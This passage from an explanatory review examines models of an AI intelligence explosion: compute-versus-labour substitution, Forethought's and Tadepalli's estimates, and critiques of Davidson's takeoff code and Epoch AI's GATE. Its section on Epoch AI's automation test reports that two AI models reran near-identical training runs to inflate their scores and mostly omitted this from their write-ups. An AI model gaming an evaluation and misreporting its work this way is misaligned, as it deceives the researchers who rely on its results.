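The experimenters also set the payoffs, making two Unsafe choices pay twice as much per round as two Safe ones. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the results can't show how people would act if one developer's catastrophe ruined everyone, as it does in the models by Tan and by Abraham and colleagues. Players also couldn't stop the race or make an agreement.

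Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. Their experiment doesn't test that advice, because every participant faced a rival and competed for the same prize. Testing it would require another group that played alone or for a smaller prize.

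## Checking whether computing power limits AI research

Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration depends on no other bottleneck emerging. The most likely bottleneck is a shortage of compute. AI researchers test ideas by training and running models, which takes chips, and a software intelligence explosion adds automated researchers but no chips. A takeoff model therefore needs an assumption about how far extra thinking can make up for experiments that can't be run for lack of chips. This assumption often determines whether the model predicts an explosion.

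Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) builds a model around the elasticity between compute and research labour, and tries to estimate it from data on four AI companies.

### The research equation

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

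dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The function F turns research compute, K, and research labour, L, into research effort:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | A constant that sets the overall speed of research |
| φ | The returns term: below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last |
| λ | The parallelisation term, at most 1: below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the speed, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work |
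| γ | The weight of compute in research effort, from 0 to 1 |
| σ | The elasticity of substitution: above 1, compute and labour replace each other easily, and below 1 they don't |

If σ is exactly 1, F is K^γ × L^(1 − γ) instead.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that a company builds an AI that can do everything its human researchers do. Its research labour becomes

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute that runs the AIs, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. Better algorithms now mean more researchers. Everything else stays fixed, including research compute.

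### Three conditions for an explosion

Whether A then grows explosively depends on σ. Take a returns term of 0.4, a parallelisation term of 0.8 and a compute weight of 0.5:

| Substitution | Condition for an explosion | With the example numbers | Explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (σ below 1) | φ > 1 | 0.4 | No |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | No |
| Easy (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | Yes |

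When substitution is hard, the fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without AI. In the intermediate case, extra researchers always help, but the weight of compute reduces their effect. When substitution is easy, more labour can eventually make up for the fixed compute, and the weight drops out of the condition.

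The number r from the earlier takeoff models equals λ/(1 − φ), which is 1.33 in this example. An r above 1 is the condition for an explosion only when substitution is easy. In the intermediate case, fixed compute cuts r to 0.67, and progress slows.

### How tightly fixed compute binds

With compute fixed at 1 and its weight still at 0.5, the function F gives these levels of research effort:

| Elasticity (σ) | Labour 1 | Labour 10 | Labour 100 | Unlimited labour |
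|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

A hundred times the labour doubles research effort at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiplies it by 30 at an elasticity of 2.

Software progress can speed up a great deal even when the condition for an explosion fails. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses the equivalent of the 0.83 row to explain the sceptics' case. In that example, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs makes software progress about 30 times faster. That would fit a year of progress into about 12 days, though it isn't an explosion by Whitfill and Wu's definition.

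The boundary at 1 is also misleading, because it describes what happens as labour grows without limit. A hundredfold increase in labour multiplies effort by 8.7 at an elasticity of 0.95 and by 11.3 at 1.05. These results are close, even though the lower elasticity rules out an explosion in the example and the higher one produces it. Someone checking a takeoff model should ask how much a stated amount of AI labour speeds up research, as well as whether the model produces an explosion.

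### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assume a company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages.

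With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute and makes an explosion possible. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the input was instead the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research runs on the scale of the company's own training runs for new models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

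A simplified history shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while a company's staff grows tenfold and its research compute and training runs both grow a thousandfold. Compute per researcher has risen a hundredfold while the relative price of compute has fallen tenfold, which implies an elasticity of 2.

We can instead count experiments. The company can afford as many frontier-sized experiments as before, so each researcher has a tenth as many. Each experiment uses a thousand times the compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs a hundred times as much relative to wages. A tenfold fall in experiments per researcher after a hundredfold rise in their relative price implies an elasticity of 0.5.

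Whether to count chips or experiments is a structural assumption, and Whitfill and Wu say the right choice isn't obvious. They report that all their robustness checks gave similar results, with easy substitution for raw compute and hard substitution for experiments. But when they calculated compute prices another way, the raw-compute estimate was 0.89. A value below 1 means substitution is hard, although the standard error of 0.10 means the true value could be slightly above 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

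### The constant ratio of research to training

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the simplified history, changing this assumption alone gives different elasticities:

| Research compute relative to training compute | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with experiments |
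|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | 3 | 0 |
| Stays constant | 2 | 0.5 |
| Falls tenfold | 1 | 1 |

The disagreement disappears in the last row. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that the experiments estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot, because a constant ratio means a company can always run the same number of frontier experiments.

The constant ratio has another effect, which the paper doesn't mention. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so it cancels out of the experiments regression, which controls for training compute. The regression then shows only how headcount varied with prices and training compute. The constant ratio also weakens one of the paper's reasons for doubting the raw-compute estimate, which is that adding training compute as a control should not have changed it. The control could easily change the estimate,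 because any error in the training figures is also in the research figures.

The 1:3 ratio of research compute to training compute is doubtful. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10 percent of this went to the final training runs of released models. By that estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on the final runs, while the ratio implies a third as much. The ratio probably comes from reported spending of $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on "compute to train models", and Epoch AI says it isn't clear what these categories mean.

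Setting the ratio to nine in every year would not change either estimate, because the ratio affects them only if it changes over time. Epoch AI finds a similar spending pattern at other companies, but recent spending can't show whether the ratio rose or fell over the decade.

Deliberately varying compute would give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill argue that the whole debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity.

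### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

In the raw-compute version of Whitfill and Wu's equation, better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips.

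The equation changes a great deal if they are right. Suppose each doubling of A doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments. Research effort then doubles whatever the elasticity, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 in all three cases. In the example, φ + λ is 1.2, so progress explodes even if labour can't replace experiments at all.

The experiments version of Whitfill and Wu's model assumes the opposite. In it, better algorithms also make a company's training runs more powerful, so useful experiments have to grow with them, and the number that fits on the chips stays the same. Eth and Davidson accept in a footnote that this could happen, writing that tests on systems the size of GPT-3 might not reveal much if the best system were the size of a hypothetical GPT-12.

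The truth may well lie between the optimistic and pessimistic cases. Suppose the number of useful experiments is proportional to A^q, where q is 1 in the optimistic case and 0 in the pessimistic one. If substitution is hard, experiments limit the rate of progress, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + qλ > 1. With the example numbers, q has to be above 0.75. A company could estimate q from its own records by checking how much the smallest experiment that still gives reliable guidance has grown as its models improved.

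Eth and Davidson describe several other ways around the compute limit. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so AI researchers might often skip large experiments. They could also find bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, and work more on methods that need little compute, such as prompting and scaffolding (software built around a model, for example to let it use tools).

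Some of these would raise the ceiling without removing it. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't affect the condition for an explosion. If AI researchers made small experiments ten times as informative and then stopped improving them, the ceiling would be ten times as high. To sustain an explosion when substitution is hard, they would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

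The sceptics' best evidence comes from past software progress, which happened while compute was growing fast. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may have been finding the easy gains at each new scale. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would not reach new scales. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

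### How Forethought's models handle the limit

Eth and Davidson estimate r from how fast software improved and how fast research effort grew. Their central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, and their estimates for four other fields, including chess programs, range from 0.8 to 3.5. They raise these estimates to allow for gains that efficiency data don't measure, such as new capabilities, and give a best guess of 1 to 4.

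Eth and Davidson then halve their estimate of r, to between 0.5 and 2, because compute would be fixed. The size of this cut is a judgment, and it matters more than anything else in their estimate. Suppose the first doubling of AI software takes a month. At an r of 2, each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the last, and the formula predicts infinite progress after about three and a half months, though Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to stop progress well before it becomes infinite. At an r of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first three take seven months and the fourth takes another eight.

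The summary says that the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and that there are plausible ways around the compute shortage. It gives neither range, so readers can't tell that holding compute fixed moves the low end from 1 to well below 1. The same halving would lower Chan and colleagues' central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95 and turn their tenfold acceleration into a slowdown. Whitfill and Wu's intermediate case, with a compute weight of 0.5, produces this halving.

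Eth and Davidson put the probability of an explosion with fixed hardware at 30 to 60 percent. They give this forecast only in a footnote because they don't want readers to anchor on it.

Training each new generation of AI also takes time. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the last, any number of runs in a row fits into 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, they fit into 8 months. But a company that uses efficiency gains to shorten training has less left over to improve its models, so progress accelerates more slowly.

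Another Forethought model from 2025, by Davidson and Houlden, uses a central r of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. Both Forethought models start when AI has automated all AI research. They also measure research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects that last assumption, since no number of first-year students could do the work of a leading AI researcher. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. An explosion requires capability to improve fast enough that the share of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking, because otherwise people become the bottleneck. It also requires efficiency to improve fast enough that the same chips supply more and more AI labour,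 because otherwise a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli turns each requirement into a ratio that must be above 1:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth / research staff growth

capability returns = k × software share × time-horizon growth / ((1 − σ) × research staff growth)

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |
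| Research staff growth per year | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Time-horizon growth per year | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| k, how quickly work thins out as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| σ, elasticity between research tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.92 means growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year. When k is 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The baseline elasticity comes from GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of automation across the economy.

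At the baseline, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are about 3.5. In a Monte Carlo simulation with 200,000 draws, both are above 1 in 49 percent of draws, and efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounts for 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent is only the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

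The elasticity accounts for only 2 percent of the variance in Tadepalli's model, although it can determine the result on its own in Whitfill and Wu's. One reason is that it measures something different in the two models. In Whitfill and Wu's, the scarce input is compute, whose weight is fixed, while in Tadepalli's it is human labour, whose weight shrinks as AI takes over more tasks. Even at an elasticity of zero, Tadepalli's baseline capability returns would be about 1.35.

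The other reason is that the model leaves out experiments and includes compute only as the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli says so in the paper and calls compute for experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, but the abstract doesn't mention the omission. Someone who read only the abstract might conclude that the debate about substitution hardly matters.

By Tadepalli's own numbers, counting compute for experiments as a research input stops the baseline from exploding. Giving that compute about two thirds of the weight produces the top of the range for staff growth, 1.15, at which efficiency returns fall to 0.80. If the compute then stayed fixed and only labour, the other third, could grow, returns would fall further, to about 0.26, in Whitfill and Wu's intermediate case.

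The estimate of efficiency growth is just as fragile. Tadepalli averages four estimates and gives the scale-independent part of Gundlach and colleagues' result a weight of one sixth. That part grew by only 0.09 a year. If it were the only kind of progress left once the stock of chips stopped growing, efficiency returns would be about 0.1.

Tadepalli suggests that a government could rule out an explosion in the model by capping efficiency progress. At the baseline, the cap would have to reduce the returns by about 6 percent. But the 95 percent interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the low end no cap is needed, and at the high end the cap would have to reduce them by about 60 percent.

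The capability estimate has more room for error, which helps because it depends on measured time horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Can AI replace the researchers?

In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, as in both Forethought models, the explosion starts when AI can fully replace human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, reports a test of how close AI is to that point. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a method for post-training, the further training that a model gets after its main training run. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent method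 that human researchers had developed and neither model had seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after accounting for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have achieved this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better, and their write-ups mostly left this out.

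Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The test covers only one invention. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. AI companies describe a larger role for AI in their research. The Decoder, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model on its own. It also reports Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction. Anthropic added that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help.

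Automating only some research tasks can still have large effects. If people must still do a tenth of the tasks, for example because someone has to check every result, unlimited AI labour in Tadepalli's model could raise research effort to about 370 times what people achieve alone. That figure uses the model's baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61. If tasks can't replace each other at all, the increase could be to 10 times what people achieve alone. A shortage of compute for experiments could lower both figures.

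The test also bears on Eth and Davidson's hope that AI researchers will get more out of each experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 got less out of theirs when they spent scarce GPU time on reruns that they knew would inflate their scores. There is some evidence that this can improve. The AI company Prime Intellect had several 2026 models run their own research and found that the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how carefully they ran them. If stronger models keep choosing better experiments, they will learn more from the same chips, but none of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method.

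## Reading the code of a compute-driven simulation

Whitfill and Wu's model is short, and its main assumption is in a single exponent. Larger takeoff models, such as Tom Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's 2025 model, GATE, are computer programs with many inputs, and some of their assumptions appear only in the code. In both of these models, AI becomes more capable as effective compute grows, so each program needs a rule that converts effective compute into the share of human work that AI can do.

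### Davidson's model, step by step

Davidson built the model for the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimates how long AI would take to get from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, counting each task by its economic value in 2020. Epoch AI wrote the code, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs. The model works like this:

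1. Full automation needs a certain amount of compute. Davidson's best guess is 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms simply reduce that amount.
2. Automating 20 percent of tasks needs less. Davidson's best guess is ten thousand times less, or 10^32 operations, but anything from ten to a hundred million times less seemed plausible.
3. Spending and research increase the effective compute of the largest training run. Without help from AI, it grows about threefold a year, which would cross the gap in about eight years.
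4. Once AI can automate 6 percent of tasks, investors notice its potential and investment jumps. In the original settings, the share of the world's chips used for training grows by about 55 percent a year before that point and 110 percent a year after it.
5. AI does a growing part of the research on chips and software, which speeds up both.

Modelling human investment in more detail raises the figure from eight years to twelve, and adding the help from AI in step 5 then lowers it to five. In Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation, the median was about three years. The figure was below 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and above 12.5 years in another tenth.

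### How 2040 became 2030

Davidson's best-guess settings gave 2040 as the year when AI could automate all cognitive tasks, and the median of the Monte Carlo runs was 2043. With newer data, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025).

The largest error was in the pace of software progress. Davidson assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but a 2026 essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that their efficiency tripled each year. Combined with growth in computing power, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year. The essay cites a recalculation by John Crox that moves full automation to 2030.

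In the recalculation, faster growth in compute and software moved the date from 2040 to 2034, and lowering the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations moved it earlier still. The lower requirement came from an estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. This made the gap between 2.5 and 100 percent important, and the model's assumptions about the first few percent are among its weakest.

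### Six thresholds from two numbers

The program needs to know how much effective compute it takes to automate 5, 10 or 50 percent of tasks, but users can't enter these amounts. They enter only the requirement for full automation, R, and the gap, G, which is how many times larger R is than the requirement for 20 percent. A critic who read the code found that it derives all the other thresholds from these two numbers. It takes the seventh root of G, here called u, and divides R by powers of u:

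50 percent: R / u^4

20 percent: R / u^7

10 percent: R / u^8.5

5 percent: R / u^9.5

0 percent: R / u^10.5

Since u^7 equals G, u^2.5 is about G^0.36. The 5 percent threshold is the 20 percent threshold divided by u^2.5, so it must fall if G grows while the 20 percent threshold stays the same.

Suppose a user comes to believe that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, perhaps because AI can learn them only through very long training by trial and error. The user's view of the easier tasks hasn't changed. To keep the 20 percent threshold at 10^32 operations, the user raises R to 10^39 and G to 10^7. The thresholds, in operations, are then:

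| Share of tasks | Davidson's settings | Harder tasks, Davidson's code | Harder tasks, critic's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10^33 | 1.0 × 10^35 | 5.1 × 10^36 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 | 3.7 × 10^30 |

If a user has learned only that the last tasks are harder, Davidson's code also makes the first ones easier. The 5 percent threshold falls by a factor of about 12. The 6 percent threshold, which triggers the jump in investment, falls about tenfold, and the jump comes about 2.5 years earlier.

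The same thing can happen when both of the user's estimates become more pessimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo's settings for the model were R = 3 × 10^29 and G = 100. Raising R to 10^33 and G to 100,000 more than triples the operations required for the 20 percent level. The 5 percent threshold still falls, from 5.8 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and investment jumps sooner.

R and G are parameters, but the rule that links the thresholds is a structural assumption. Any change to R and G that makes full automation harder also moves at least one of the 5 and 20 percent thresholds, so Monte Carlo runs can't test the rule either.

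Davidson doesn't seem to have believed this rule. The full report says the stretch from 1 to 20 percent is probably at least about as long, in factors of ten, as the stretch from 20 to 100 percent, but the code makes the whole stretch from 0 to 20 percent half as long. Davidson chose the shape partly for convenience. When the critic changed the thresholds to match Davidson's stated view, full automation came a little over two years sooner in the simulation.

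### What the critic's rewrite changes

In the critic's version, the thresholds below 20 percent are fixed fractions of the 20 percent threshold, so they change only when it changes. The 50 percent threshold is a weighted average of the 20 and 100 percent thresholds. The critic chose the fractions and weights to reproduce Davidson's thresholds at the original settings.

The harder tasks then don't affect when investment jumps. The time from 20 percent to full automation is 11 years, compared with about 8.6 in Davidson's code.

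The critic also tried the opposite case, in which an AI that can automate 20 percent of tasks needs only one trick to automate the rest. R is then about equal to the 20 percent threshold, and G is close to 1. Davidson's code puts all the thresholds at nearly the same level, so investment jumps about three years later than before, and full automation arrives only a little over a year sooner. In the rewrite, investment jumps when it did before, and full automation arrives 3.4 years sooner.

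The rewrite has a structural assumption of its own. When G is large, its 50 percent threshold depends almost entirely on R, so making the hardest tasks a thousand times harder raises that threshold nearly a thousandfold. In Davidson's code, the same change raises it only about twentyfold. This difference probably accounts for some of the extra time in the rewrite.

Davidson replied that if tasks lie close together above 20 percent, then, other things being equal, the easy tasks below 20 percent should also lie closer together, which the rewrite doesn't allow. The critic accepted this as a drawback, but had wanted to expose the assumption rather than offer a better one. A third input for tasks below 20 percent would let users choose either view without editing the program.

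### Inputs that move together

Davidson concluded from the model that, for a given R, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. The reason is visible in the code. Widening G while R stays fixed lowers all the other thresholds, so useful AI arrives, attracts money and starts helping with research sooner.

The critic agrees that this follows from the model, but doubts that we can learn much about the world from it. The result comes from changing only G, but whatever makes takeoff slow might change other inputs too. If some tasks are very hard to automate, for example, AI labour may also be a poor replacement for the people who still do those tasks in research.

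To show how much this matters, the critic raised G from 10^4 to 10^7, lowered the elasticity of substitution in research from 0.67 to 0.44, and removed the option of making up for less training by running the AI longer. Takeoff became slower and full automation came later, with R unchanged. Davidson's lesson therefore holds only if the causes of a slow takeoff are roughly independent of the causes of a late arrival, and the critic found no argument in the report that they are.

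Fixing the thresholds wouldn't answer this objection, because the objection is about which inputs a user changes together. It applies to any model that users explore by moving one slider at a time.

Redefining an input can also cause problems. The model has a fixed list of tasks, but automation may create new ones that AI can't do. Davidson suggests accounting for these by including them in R and making tasks harder to substitute for each other. The critic points out that the number of new tasks depends on how long automation takes, so a user would have to forecast the takeoff before choosing the R used to predict it.

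Davidson has acknowledged several other limitations. The model moves workers instantly to tasks that AI can't do. More realistic delays would slow takeoff, although Davidson expects them to matter less in AI research than elsewhere. The model also leaves out the cost of data. Davidson called the treatment of investment a significant weakness because the jump at 6 percent isn't based on what any firm expects to earn. He said Epoch AI was working on a model that would derive investment from future profits.

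### How GATE links investment to automation

*GATE* (2025) describes a world economy that divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI. AI spending goes to chips or to research into better chips and software. The resulting effective compute is used to train more capable AI, which can do more kinds of tasks, or to run more copies of existing AI, which do more of each task. This raises output, some of which goes back into AI.

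In the model, adding as many chips in a year as the world already has costs ten times as much as adding them slowly, according to the formula in Epoch AI's documentation. About 30 percent of chips also wear out each year.

By default, automating every task takes about 3 × 10^36 operations of effective training compute. Part of this can come from letting AI work on a problem for longer, which by default makes a training run equivalent to one about 300 times as large. AI automates nothing below a certain amount of compute, and each tenfold increase above that amount automates the same additional share of tasks.

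That straight line creates a milder version of the flaw in Davidson's code. If a user makes full automation a thousand times harder and keeps the 20 percent threshold fixed, the 5 percent threshold falls by a factor of about 3.7. But GATE has no jump in investment at 6 percent, so the effect on dates may be quite different.

In GATE, the tasks that AI can't yet do also limit the gain from automating the others. At the default elasticity of about 0.61, unlimited AI labour on 30 percent of tasks could raise the economy's effective labour only about 2.5-fold, even if all the displaced workers moved to other tasks. At 50 percent the limit is about 5.8-fold, and at 70 percent about 21-fold. Very fast growth midway through automation therefore requires AI to take over new tasks quickly, because automating any fixed share of tasks gives only a limited gain.

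### An investor who knows the future

One imaginary decision maker, whom economists call a social planner, makes all the investment choices in GATE. The planner maximises the value of present and future consumption for a typical household, and by default knows exactly how automation will unfold, including that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

Investors in Davidson's model wait until AI can automate 6 percent of tasks. GATE's planner invests long before that because it already knows what AI will be worth. Potlogea and Ho of Epoch AI report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that the optimal investment for 2025 in the default run was $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. They compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to the Stargate data centres. They attribute the size of the figure to the $50 trillion that workers worldwide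 are paid each year, much of which would go to AI after full automation.

Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why real investment is so much lower than in GATE. They suggest that firms can't capture all the benefits, fear regulation or doubt that AI can do physical work, but they accept that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weak while nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the planner's perfect foresight.

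### The range of results

In the default run, world economic growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do 50 to 70 percent. The run also projects 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The AI Futures Project reports that, under GATE's median settings, AI becomes able to do every task in 2034.

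Epoch AI built three optional additions that make the model less aggressive:

- Firms capture only part of the benefit of research, so they do less of it.
- Investors are unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do.
- Workers can't move from automated tasks to other ones.

With all three switched on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks and still becomes explosive around full automation. The first two together reduce initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho conclude that rapid growth is more robust than they had expected.

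These tests are less severe than they sound, because the simulation still reaches the highest level of automation that investors consider possible, even when they are unsure. In Potlogea and Ho's run, investors gave a 50 percent chance that AI could never do more than 30 percent of tasks, but the simulation itself had no such limit. The run therefore shows only what happens when investors doubt full automation and are wrong. To see what happens if their doubts are correct, a user has to remove full automation from the list of possibilities.

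The addition for research may also have very little effect. Potlogea and Ho set it to 10, and according to the documentation, it divides research spending by that number. But the formula for chip research raises spending to the power of 0.14, so dividing spending by 10 slows progress by only about 28 percent. This may be one reason initial investment barely changed when they included the addition.

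#### Slips between the prose and the formulas

The documentation's formula for that addition seems to be missing a factor. As printed, it would make an extra dollar of research more rewarding, but the addition is meant to make it less rewarding.

The documentation also gives an example in which an investment as large as the existing capital stock loses about 70 percent of its value to the costs of rapid growth. But the formula beside it gives a loss of about 27 percent, with the other 73 percent becoming new capital.

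A third slip is in one of the two inputs that set the automation line. The text measures this input from the point where automation begins, but the formula measures it from 20 percent automation. With the default numbers, automation begins at about 4 × 10^30 operations under the text's definition and 10^29 under the formula's, a thirtyfold difference.

None of this shows that the program itself is wrong. A reader would have to look at the code to find out which version produced the results.

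### What no setting can express

Epoch AI published a review of GATE by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had spent about three hours on it and skimmed some sections. Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at describing how income from AI pays for more chip factories, but that it made "fatal assumptions" about takeoff, which amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people.

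Greenblatt tried the website and found that even its 95th percentile scenario was less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median expectation. No parameter settings seemed to close the gap, but Greenblatt wasn't sure, partly because the website was slow and one simulation never finished.

The equations largely support this suspicion. In GATE, the speed of software research depends on the current level of software and how many dollars the planner spends. No term represents the number or ability of AI researchers. Better AI can speed up research only by making the economy richer, after which the planner may spend more. The chip equation works the same way, and its exponent is so small that doubling the pace of chip progress takes about 140 times the spending.

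A software intelligence explosion needs a more direct link between better AI and faster research than GATE has. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge in a footnote that the model can't produce such an explosion as people usually imagine it. In GATE, software could improve by several factors of ten within a year only if the whole economy also grew absurdly fast, for example by more than 1,000 percent a year. Using GATE's forecasts to argue that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely would therefore be circular.

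Some of Greenblatt's other objections are partly about parameters. Greenblatt asked whether AI could speed up chip factory construction. A user can shorten the default two years it takes to expand the chip supply, but the new value applies throughout the run and can't shrink further as AI improves. Greenblatt also noticed that GATE doesn't set aside any compute for experiments, so it can't represent the dispute over whether labour can replace compute in AI research.

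The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE more favourably and recommended publication. He praised its treatment of bottlenecks but objected that the elasticity between tasks never changes. An AI that at first assists skilled workers might later replace or manage them, and Golub thought that allowing for this could significantly alter the results. He also wanted more discussion of new tasks, which both GATE and Davidson's model leave out.

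Epoch AI had named many of the limits itself. *GATE* lists that the model has no data constraints, uses a fixed set of tasks and leaves out productivity growth from anything other than AI. In the documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, and advises using them for broad patterns. It also warns that the program can fail to find the planner's best choice for some settings, so a surprising result may be a numerical error.

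Potlogea and Ho respond to critics on both sides, though they don't mention Greenblatt. Sceptics object that GATE omits robotics and the slow spread of new technology, while some AI researchers find it far too conservative. Potlogea and Ho infer that people who are very confident in either direction are probably overconfident. But omissions that push in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel, and nobody has measured how large these are.

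Their suggestion that the world should invest more also assumes that AI is safe however fast it is developed. The $25 trillion is the best investment for a planner who values only consumption, in a model (GATE) where AI can't cause a catastrophe. Golub points out that AI research also carries risks that the firms doing it don't bear, so slowing it down might benefit society. Potlogea and Ho agree that such harms have to be weighed against their result.

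## Checking the curve behind a forecast date

Davidson's model and GATE both need a rule that converts effective compute into automated work. The timelines model behind AI 2027 instead extends a trend that METR measures, the growth of AI time horizons. This requires choosing a shape for the extended curve, and that choice can largely determine the forecast date.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The timelines model was meant to show that such a date was plausible. It forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, defined as an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a somewhat higher bar than the Automated Coder in the group's later model.

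In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the method and the code. The simpler of the model's two versions works like this:

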